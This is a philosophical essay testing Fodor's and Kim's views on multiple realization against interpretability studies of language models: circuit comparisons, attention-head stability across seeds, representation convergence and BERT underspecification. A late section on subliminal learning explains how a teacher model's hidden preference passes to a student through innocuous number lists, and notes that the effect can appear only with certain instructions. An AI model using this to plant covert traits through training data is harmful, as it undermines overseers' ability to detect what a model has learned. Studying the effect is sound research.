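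Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the name task through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At every size, name movers appeared after two to eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words), around the time the models learned the task. Later in training, some heads lost their roles and other heads took over, while performance held steady and the overall algorithm stayed the same. So the parts that fill a role can change within a single model even without damage. Larger models used more components to carry out much the same algorithm.

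The circuits in Pythia and GPT-2 small both have copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that is already in the text and looks likely to come next. In GPT-2 small these heads lower the score of the right name. In Pythia, however, both names are already likely by that stage, and the heads lower the score of the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong one. The negative mover in GPT-2 medium does the same, at least in effect. Suppression can therefore be helpful or harmful within the GPT-2 family, so this difference does not separate GPT-2 from Pythia.

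### Comparing models without interpreting them

In these studies, researchers had to work out each model's circuit before they could judge whether two circuits were alike. Sun and Toneva proposed a way to skip that step. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, meaning that any network that fits one also fits the other. An interpretation is an algorithm at a fixed level of detail, and its implementations are its realizers.

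Nobody can list every realizer of an algorithm, so their procedure, called Congruity, works with samples. For two networks, it goes as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Score 1 if the first network's variants are at least as close to each other as to the outsider, and 0 otherwise. "Close" means that a linear transformation maps one set of activations onto the other with little error.
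3. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed, and add the two scores.
4. Repeat this many times and call the average total s. The congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

If each network's variants are always closer to each other than to the other network's variants, s is 2 and the congruity is 0. If the variants are so mixed that each comparison is equally likely to go either way, s and the congruity are both about 1. If the first network's variants are closer to each other in 90% of their comparisons and the second's in 80%, s is 1.7 and the congruity is 0.3.

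The formula can assign perfect congruity to two groups of variants that are plainly different. Suppose the first network's variants are tightly clustered at the centre of a wide scatter of the second's. The first network's variants win every comparison and the second's lose every one, so s is 1 and the congruity is perfect.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on their list-checking networks and got the average of 0.43 between different sorting procedures. The procedures all start by sorting the list but finish differently. One sorts in descending order and adds each number's position, counting from zero, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 2, 1 and then 3, 3, 3. Another checks that neighbours in the sorted list are always the same distance apart. A middling score makes sense for procedures that overlap in this way.

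They then applied Congruity to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with outputs from a sentence with the names swapped. The average score was 0.73 for pairs within one family, 0.92 for pairs within the other, and 0.13 for pairs across families. They concluded that, for this task, interpreting the Pythia model with 160 million weights is enough to interpret the one with 2.8 billion.

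Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, were more alike than the rest. Sun and Toneva could not explain this. Helpful suppression might account for the first pair, but it makes the second more puzzling.

### What Congruity assumes

The method requires users to know which components are unimportant. Self-repair makes this harder to establish, because removing an important head may barely change the output if a backup head takes over. The method also assumes that the two networks give similar outputs on the task and that a linear transformation can capture what their activations have in common.

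The choice of alterations determines the level of detail at which Congruity compares algorithms. Researchers have to choose some level, since Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, all networks with the same outputs count as equivalent. Their proof is closely related to the result that one network can fit many algorithms.

They also prove a bound on how different two algorithms can be, given how different the networks' activations are:

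d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d(R₁, R₂) + error terms

The left side is the distance between the two algorithms' sets of realizers, and d(R₁, R₂) is the distance between the two networks' activations. Each κ is the largest distance between any two realizers of one algorithm. If κ is large, the algorithms could be far apart even when the activations match perfectly, so the guarantee is weakest for the algorithms that matter most to Fodor, those with very different realizers.

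I would add a simpler worry about the result for GPT-2 and Pythia.

Models in one family share their training text, vocabulary and most of their design, and any of these could make their activations similar even if they run different algorithms. The calibration avoided this by varying the architecture within each group. A comparable test on language models would need two members of one family that solve a task differently, or members of different families that solve it the same way. Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2 predicting ordinary text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech, which is some evidence that the baseline is not zero.

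### Different circuits, same computation

Reports that circuits differ need as much scrutiny as reports that they match. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C again, and must continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and added a fifth, mixed condition. They ran a program that deletes a model's connections one by one, keeping only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, produced 75 circuits.

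The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. But two from the same band shared only 38%, so most of the variation came from drawing a new sample of words. Connections that the program found for just one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band.

In every model above 70 million weights, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The connections found in all five recovered only 14% to 71%, depending on the model. The likely reason is that some connections can substitute for each other, so small differences in the sample determine which one the program keeps.

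To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table, depending on the first symbol. The circuits for copying and recall overlapped little, and the connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

These findings cover one family, and only word frequency varied. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, but the researchers did not test the name task, where sentence structure may matter more. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Franco and colleagues found in 2026 that different sentence templates produced systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and that the same name mover could carry different internal signals. They did not test whether those circuits were interchangeable.

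The study is also relevant to comparisons of whole heads, such as the one that found two tasks sharing 25 heads in GPT-2 medium. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised the accuracy of the strictly shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two circuits can therefore contain the same heads but depend on different connections between them.

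### Whether a family is a structure type

In Kim's restricted bridge laws, S → (M ⇄ P), S is the type of structure and P is the physical state. If P names particular heads, S cannot be the Pythia family, because its members have different numbers of heads and layers. It can't even be one Pythia model throughout its training, since different heads perform the task at different points.

A family does much better if P describes heads by what they read and write. The description "a head that copies the name it draws on, steered by heads that detect repetition" fits models of several sizes. Kim could accept this, since he thought people's brains were alike enough for neuroscience without matching neuron for neuron. The description is still partly functional, so someone has to explain how each head's weights do the copying. Wang and colleagues did some of this for GPT-2 small. When they passed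 the model's early representation of a name through a name mover's weights, the name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

On this evidence, a model's family is a reasonable first guess at its structure type, but the type has to be defined by its mechanism. Findings from GPT-2 small correctly predicted the effect of adjusting GPT-2 medium's inhibition heads, but they would have given the wrong prediction about the negative mover, because GPT-2 medium belongs with Pythia for that component.

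Fodor could still cite the broader pattern of detecting the repeated name, avoiding it and copying the other, to the extent that it describes both families. The sentences that repeat both names could test this. If Pythia models make the same error on them as GPT-2 small, then a regularity that isn't part of the task's definition holds across two families whose congruity is only 0.13. If they don't, Kim's advice to examine each family's mechanism first would have been sound.

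## Language models retrained from different seeds

The models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families differ in size, so comparing them can't show whether two networks with the same design and training data would share a mechanism. Retraining one model from a new seed tests this directly. If the networks work differently inside, each of Kim's local reductions might cover only one of them. If they work alike, one reduction covers them all, and networks trained this way lack the variety that Fodor's argument relies on.

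The universality hypothesis therefore challenges radical multiple realizability, the view that one kind can have any number of realizers with almost nothing in common.

### From matching neurons to Platonic representations

In 2015, Li and colleagues proposed ways to match neurons across independently trained networks. Olah and colleagues named the universality hypothesis in 2020. Their evidence came mainly from networks that classify photographs, and they described it as anecdotal.

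In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a much larger claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then did the same for the captions in a language model and counted the overlap. The overlap was larger for better language models.

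In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that many similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks score higher by chance on some measures, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recomputed the scores, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

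One of these measures is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each network's states are for every pair of inputs. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction, but only 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. So the networks increasingly became more alike in which items are close together, but not in how far apart the items are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this similarity extends beyond close neighbours to the links that hold the whole set of items together, but weakens as they require the lengths of those links to match more exactly.

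The shared neighbours may also reflect little more than broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million images. With 1,024 images, a vision model and a language model shared about 1.4 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. With 15 million, they shared 0.08. For a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour could now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's was a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data did not show this drop.

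These comparisons change nearly everything about a network at once. Retraining from a new seed is a much more controlled test.

### Attention heads in 1,210 retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, ran this test on language models with 7 million to 124 million weights. They trained 13 designs with each of two optimizers (the programs that adjust the weights) and counted each combination as an architecture, giving 26. The smaller designs had two, four or eight layers and eight or sixteen attention heads per layer, with or without MLPs. They trained each of these 50 times with each optimizer, and the largest design, the 12-layer GPT-2 small, five times with each, for a total of 1,210 models.

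They compared heads by their attention patterns. An attention pattern is a table showing how much weight a head gives to each earlier word when it processes each word of a text. These tables are directly comparable across models because their rows and columns stand for words, not neurons. To score a head's stability:

1. Take one head and a head from the same layer of a retrained copy, and calculate the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on a text.
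2. Average this over 100 texts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the copy, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other copies.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose in the last layers. Most of the deeper designs had a similar dip near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still best matched heads in the same layer, though heads in middle layers more often matched those in neighbouring layers.

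Bali and colleagues tested how much unstable heads matter by switching off heads one at a time and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, switching off a less stable head tended to hurt predictions more than switching off a stable one. The correlations were small and noisy, but they give no support to the idea that unstable heads do little, like the two attention heads in McCann's small transformer that had large weights but almost no effect.

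### How to read a score of 0.70

On short texts, a cosine similarity of 0.70 is weak evidence that two attention heads do the same thing, because unrelated heads can score almost as high. Suppose one head always attends to the previous word and another always attends to the first word. On a three-word text, the first word can only attend to itself, and the second word's previous word is the first word. The heads therefore differ only on the third word, and their similarity is 2/3, or 0.67. On a text of n words it is 2/n, which is 0.04 for 50 words. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as texts got longer, which they attributed to more varied interactions between words. Part of the fall may occur because this forced agreement on the first two words has less effect on the similarity in longer texts.

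The best-match step also favors layers whose heads resemble one another. Several heads in one model can match the same head in another, and a head is more likely to have a good match if the candidates are all similar to it. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were the least like their neighbors. So the dip in the middle could partly reflect a greater variety of heads within each model, as well as more variation between models. Matching heads one-to-one would help separate the two effects.

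### Weight decay and the residual stream

Bali and colleagues trained half of their models with Adam and half with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay made heads clearly more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, and it hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

They tried AdamW because they had noticed that heads were less stable in layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in every design with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96.

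Weight decay penalizes rescaled copies of a network, but removing these trivial differences would not have changed the score. Doubling a head's query weights and halving the key weights they are multiplied with leaves its attention pattern unchanged. The attention patterns themselves must therefore have become more alike. This is evidence that the penalty on large weights reduces the variety of mechanisms, which further weakens Rosenberg's argument when applied to networks.

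For each position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Bali and colleagues found that it was consistently more stable across copies trained from different seeds than the heads that write to it, and that the choice of optimizer made little difference. The stream could be more stable because different contributions can add up to the same total. For example, the heads in one model might contribute 3 and 5, and those in another 2 and 6, but the later layers would receive 8 in both.

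However, Bali and colleagues measured the two kinds of stability on different scales, using cosine similarity for heads and CKA for the residual stream. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. If two unrelated networks each produced 100 random lists of 512 numbers, the width of the smaller models, the simplest version of CKA would give them a score of about 0.84. Real activations vary mainly in a few directions, so their chance score should be lower, and Bali and colleagues used a more complicated version of CKA. But without a score for shuffled texts, we can't tell how much more stable the residual stream is than the heads.

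If the contents of the residual stream are more stable across copies than the attention heads are, Kim could treat those contents as the realizer and apply one reduction to all the copies. He would still need a separate account of how each copy's heads produce them. Fodor could point out that the contents are then multiply realized by the heads.

### Neurons and features

Individual neurons recur much less often. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs.

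McCann found that rotation explains some differences between seeds in the features of the residual stream. It is a less plausible explanation for differences between neurons, because rotating a layer of neurons usually changes what the network computes. Two layers could still do the same job with different neurons, just as different sets of waves can add up to nearly the same curve. The low percentage therefore rules out strong universality for single neurons, but not for what whole layers compute.

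Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this problem by finding features that are spread over many neurons, but the features they find also depend on the random seed used to train them. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train two autoencoders on the same network, often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary. The size of the dictionary also affects how many recur. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second autoencoder when the dictionary had 512 entries, but only 54.5% when it had 32,768.

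This variation can't be evidence of multiple realization, because there is only one network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers an explanation for much of it. The features that fail to recur still lie within regions of activation space that do recur. Different sets of features can describe the same region, just as we can describe any position in a field by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest. The features that did recur carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activations and preserve its predictions.

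Any comparison of language models should therefore start by comparing two autoencoders trained on the same model. The earlier study of Mamba and Pythia did this, and the mismatch between two autoencoders on the same Pythia model accounted for most of the mismatch between two Pythia models trained from different seeds.

### Agreement on what, but not on where or how

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) split the question of universality into three parts. It compared two models trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts.

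For each concept, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote many pieces of code that used it in different ways and recorded which neurons were active on all of them. Wilam then removed those that were also active when the keyword "for" appeared without a loop, for example in a comment. The share of neurons left measures how much of the model's response is specific to the concept rather than the word.

Concepts with more concept-specific neurons in one model tended to have more in the other, with rank correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. However, the share of concept-specific neurons peaked in different layers, around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both programming languages. For six simple Python concepts, including "import" and "break", many neurons were already active in layers 2 and 3 of Qwen, while almost none were active in DeepSeek until layers 10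 to 12.

Wilam concluded that universality applies to content, not to how the computation is organized. That would fit Fodor's view, since a pattern in the content would hold across differently organized machinery. But two models can agree on which concepts get more neurons without having the same representations of them. Wilam also found that concepts with ambiguous keywords tend to have fewer neurons of their own, so the shared ranking may only reflect how programmers use those words.

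Some of the disagreement could come from the method. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its activation exceeded 0.5 in absolute value, and used this cutoff for both models. If activations are generally larger in one model, or grow at different rates through the layers, the same cutoff will produce different profiles. The two models also came from different developers, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference a new seed alone would have produced.

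Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, found more detailed agreement on content. They wrote 18 kinds of reasoning problem in six forms, including English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation, and gave them to five language models from three families. In each model, they found ten directions in the middle layers that distinguish the kinds of reasoning regardless of form. They then ran a model on a problem in one form and replaced its internal state along only these ten directions with the values from the same problem in another form. After this change, 90% to 96% of the model's ten most likely next words stayed in the top ten. When they replaced the whole state, only 44% to 56% did.

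They also compared the ten directions across models and found correlations above 0.79 for every pair. This supports universality for one small part of what the models represent, though the method selects the best-matching combinations of directions, which tends to produce high correlations. The form of a problem influenced the whole state much more than the kind of reasoning did.

### Why harder tasks might leave fewer solutions

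In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins gave a reason to expect convergence, which they called the contravariance principle. For a network of a given size, the harder the task, the fewer ways there are to do it, and the more similar any two successful networks are likely to be. They therefore agree with Block, and disagree with Rosenberg, about the effect of complexity.

Cao and Yamins stated the principle informally. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of it by distinguishing weak from strong alignment. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, possibly with a constant added, turns the values entering one network's units into those entering the other's. They are strongly aligned if the individual units also match, apart from their order and scale.

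The proof for ReLU units depends on the kink at zero in a graph of a unit's output, where the unit switches on. Linear maps can't create or remove kinks. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a ReLU layer, their kinks must therefore occur on the same inputs, so their units must match.

This applies only to units that the task really uses, meaning that some inputs fall on each side of the kink and the next layer reads the result. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can solve the task, and let d be the number of units in the layer. Then

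share of matching units ≥ m / d

If a layer has 512 units and the task needs at least 384 of them, at least 75% must match. A harder task needs more units and so guarantees a closer match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that under similar conditions, weak alignment in the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable.

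That conclusion is stronger than the theorems support for large networks. The theorems assume that the two networks are already linearly related, at least in the last layer, and they are most informative about networks with little redundancy. Language models have plenty of redundancy. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when others fail. So few of GPT-2's neurons recur across seeds that at least one of the theorems' conditions must be far from satisfied.

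A task's difficulty also depends on the network's size, because a larger network has more ways to do the same task. This fits the finding by Bali and colleagues that retrained copies differ more in deeper models, since their two-, four- and eight-layer models all learned from the same text. It also means that bigger models will be more alike only if the task gets harder faster than the network gains ways to do it.

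Evidence from easier tasks is consistent with the principle. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that recurrent networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions to several small tasks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks that learned to switch between rhythms, and compares this to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different circuits perform the same function. But a proper test would train copies of one design on increasingly difficult tasks and measure how much the copies differ on each.

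### Convergence by task or by recipe

If retrained copies were nearly identical, the task might have forced the similarity, or it might come from other things the copies share, such as their architecture, training documents and optimizer. The effect of weight decay gives some support to the second explanation. Copies trained with AdamW were more alike than copies trained with Adam. Both groups predicted the same text about equally well, so the task allowed either degree of similarity.

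The same concern applies to the Platonic hypothesis. People produced both the text and the photographs used as data, mostly about the same things. Two networks that group cars with cars may have learned this from the world or from human habits of describing and photographing it. To test whether the task is responsible, researchers would have to vary the data, the architecture and the optimizer separately and see whether the mechanism stays the same.

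*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes research showing that language models can retain a fingerprint of the seed they were trained from. The fingerprint is enough to tell two networks apart, but it may have nothing to do with how they work, so it doesn't settle whether they work the same way.

Even if every seed led to the same realizer, multiple realizability would still hold, because other realizers would be possible, as Sun and Toneva's list-checking networks show. Putnam's argument requires only that possibility, and Fodor's list of realizers would remain open-ended even if training only ever produced one of them.

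But Kim would have most of what he wanted if every network trained in the usual way had the same mechanism. Researchers could study one network and apply the results to the rest, and the unusual realizers would matter only to someone who set out to build them. The seed studies don't yet justify assuming a shared mechanism for attention heads or neurons. The evidence is stronger for the residual stream, but researchers need to compare it with chance before they can say how much stronger.

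## Networks that behave alike until the inputs or the training change

Differences in attention heads and neurons may matter even when retrained networks give the same answers, because researchers can check those answers only on a limited set of inputs and only for the networks as they are when tested.

The hand-built network that compares two pairs would still be right on all inputs of 0s and 1s without the −0.99 terms in its output unit, so the seven-variable circuit is an abstraction of both versions. Their answers differ only when the inputs can include other numbers.

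### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar problem in a trained language model. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrower task, here judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on 93.1% of their answers on average.

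The next test used sentence pairs that a model cannot judge by matching words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On such swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most copies were evidently treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The copies behaved more alike when the first sentence was a passive, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", and none scored above 4% on these.

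According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that handled such sentences better and the copies that relied on shared words have weights in separate regions of low error, and that weights between those regions give higher error. This suggests that the copies learned two kinds of solution rather than differing only in ability.

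Researchers call a training recipe underspecified when it can produce models that score alike on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treated this as a problem for the whole field. Picking the best of the trained models is not a reliable solution. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared models trained with different random seeds by how often a proof could guarantee that small changes to an image would leave the answer the same. For digit images, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, but for the Mars Frost dataset the correlation between test sets was as low as 0.31.

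### Counting brackets or nesting them

More recent work shows that the problem persists in networks that have learned their task almost perfectly, and that researchers can sometimes predict it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every training string either passed both rules, like `(())`, or failed both, like `))`. The rules disagree only on strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest properly.

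All the networks scored at least 99% on strings like those in training. On the new strings, most fell into either a counting group or a nesting group. A third group, made up of single-layer networks trained without weight decay, accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because half of the invalid ones begin with an opening bracket. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar inputs.

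They also found that certain attention heads helped predict which rule a network would follow. In some networks, these heads distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Networks with heads that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. But when the researchers switched the heads off, they found that some types had been working against the nesting rule, so the heads could help predict the rule even when they did not carry it out.

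The effect of switching off a head on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new strings. This is a problem for causal abstraction because researchers usually run interchange interventions on familiar inputs, so an algorithm can pass that test and still misdescribe what the network does on other inputs.

These results need not be a problem for Fodor. The counting and nesting networks run different algorithms that give the same outputs on the training data, so they are not two realizers of one algorithm. The networks with the leftover rule are harder to classify because they seem to run one algorithm on familiar strings and another on new ones.

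### Same outputs, different learning

Some networks give the same output on every possible input but respond differently to further training. One example is the earlier two-unit network, with y = 2h1 + 3h2, and its rescaled copy, in which the incoming weights of h1 are ten times larger and its outgoing weight is a tenth as large. In a step of gradient descent, each weight changes in proportion to its effect on the output, so the output changes in proportion to the sum of the squares of those effects. For the input (3, 1), this sum is 150 in the original network and 506.4 in the copy. The same training example, with the same step size, therefore moves the copy's output more than three times as far.

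Reordering the units does not change how a network learns, because each weight keeps its effect on the output. Two rescaled copies of a network share a mechanism for getting the answer, but anyone predicting how they will learn has to treat them differently.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's traits from data that has no apparent connection with them. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

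1. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls".
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any response that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, using many different phrasings.

The student often names owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix) in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cat experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The student named cats in 91.1% of 2,000 answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model. A student trained on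 numbers from a teacher without the cat instruction named them in 2.9%, so training on numbers alone does not create the preference.

Cloud and colleagues also devised a much smaller version that is easier to analyze. A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment with 100 seeds and three extra outputs. The students classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. In a similar experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues, accuracy was 75% when teacher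 and student shared their starting weights and 9.5% when they did not.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights during its training, and let J be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output that the student copies. If the change is small, it shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ. The student starts where the teacher started, so this shift is exactly the error it has to correct. Its first step is then proportional to JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

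Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student cannot move in the direction opposite to the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. If the teacher's change was a small step that reduced its error on some task, the student's step will not, to a first approximation, increase the student's error on that task.

Suppose the only output is w1 + 2w2, the teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and the teacher moves to (3, −1). The teacher's output is now 1, so the student steps in the direction (1, 2), and its overlap with the teacher's change is 3 − 2 = 1. A student that started at (5, 0) would have an output of 5 and would need to lower it by 4, so it would step in the direction (−4, −8), with an overlap of −12 + 8 = −4. This step would bring its output closer to the teacher's but move its weights against the teacher's change.

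The theorem assumes a shared starting point, small changes and a single step by the student. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that it guarantees nothing about a whole training run. The overlap can also be zero if the copied outputs don't reflect the teacher's change. In their experiments, a shared start was not always enough for students to pick up that change. They trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing while still classifying digits normally. The students started from the weights the teachers had before this training, and copied only the teachers' digit outputs on digit images. A small plain network confused the clothes at 41% of its teacher's rate, and small convolutional networks (a design for images) almost never did.

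Kitkana and Arora tested whether the overlap lasts through many steps. It was positive in 78% of the steps but tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, the students' accuracy on digits fell to 10%, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the overlap caused the transfer.

### How closely the models have to match

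*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the shared start is required because the student needs the same structures that turned the teacher's bias into a shift in its numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found this requirement too strict. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and compared these students with controls trained on neutral numbers. The table gives results for Pythia models with 160 million weights and for pairs that combine Pythia with OLMo, another family of open models. The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal.

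| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are well above chance, so transfer does not require the same starting weights or even the same architecture, but it is far stronger within a single model. Only pairs within a single model meet the theorem's first assumption, because the relevant starting point is the model just before fine-tuning, not its initial random weights.

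The signal also differed between the families. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, keeping only how often each number had come first in the teacher's lists. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Someone who had studied only Pythia would have wrongly concluded that number frequencies carry most of the preference in both families. Kim would have expected this difference if the two families work differently inside.

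Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of why the match matters. The teacher's instruction works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. The vector makes the teacher favor cats and, as a side effect, changes the numbers it outputs. A student trained on those outputs learns a similar vector, and with it the preference. The side effects differ between models. Applying OLMo's own vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had produced under the same traits.

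Nief and colleagues argued that the whole phenomenon is an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction restricted to a few directions. Feng and colleagues found that after training on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a LoRA student restricted to one direction named cats 87% of the time, while a student whose weights were all free to change named them only 3% of the time. But other ways of limiting the weight changes also strengthened the transfer, and with far more data the transfer occurred without LoRA.

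Nief and colleagues also found that the effect of further training can depend on the input. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, always with Qwen's standard opening instruction. At the best LoRA setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. A test without the instruction would have missed most of the change.

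### Crabs in warm water

A similar case occurs in crabs and lobsters, where a small circuit of neurons produces a three-part rhythm that moves part of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed with computer models that very different settings of such a circuit can produce nearly the same rhythm. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the real circuit's properties vary two- to sixfold. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that as the water warms, the rhythm speeds up but each neuron keeps its place in the cycle, until the rhythm breaks down at some high temperature. Animals that looked alike in normal conditions respond differently to such stress, and *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* attributes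 this to differences in how readily their neurons conduct electrical currents.

### Other things being equal

Fodor never claimed that the laws of the special sciences hold without exception. His defender can say that the crab's neurons fire in a fixed order other things being equal, that extreme heat violates this condition, and that the neurons' electrical properties explain why the rhythm then fails. This is a good reply, because biologists can state the normal temperature range without mentioning those properties. Similarly, it may be a good generalization that training on lists of numbers does not change a model's favorite animal. Training on lists from a teacher with nearly the same weights as the model is an exception, and the overlap between the two models' weight changes explains it.

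The reply works less well for BERT, because the copies were wrong 81% of the time on average on sentences with subject and object swapped. A law that BERT judges correctly whether one sentence follows from another, other things being equal, would have to exclude a large class of ordinary sentences.

For the law to be useful for prediction, its exceptions must also be foreseeable. Kim could say that "unless teacher and student have matching weights" restricts the law to certain structures, as he recommended. But a developer can apply that restriction just by knowing that both models came from the same base model. That is a fact about the realizers, though one much easier to find out than how they work.

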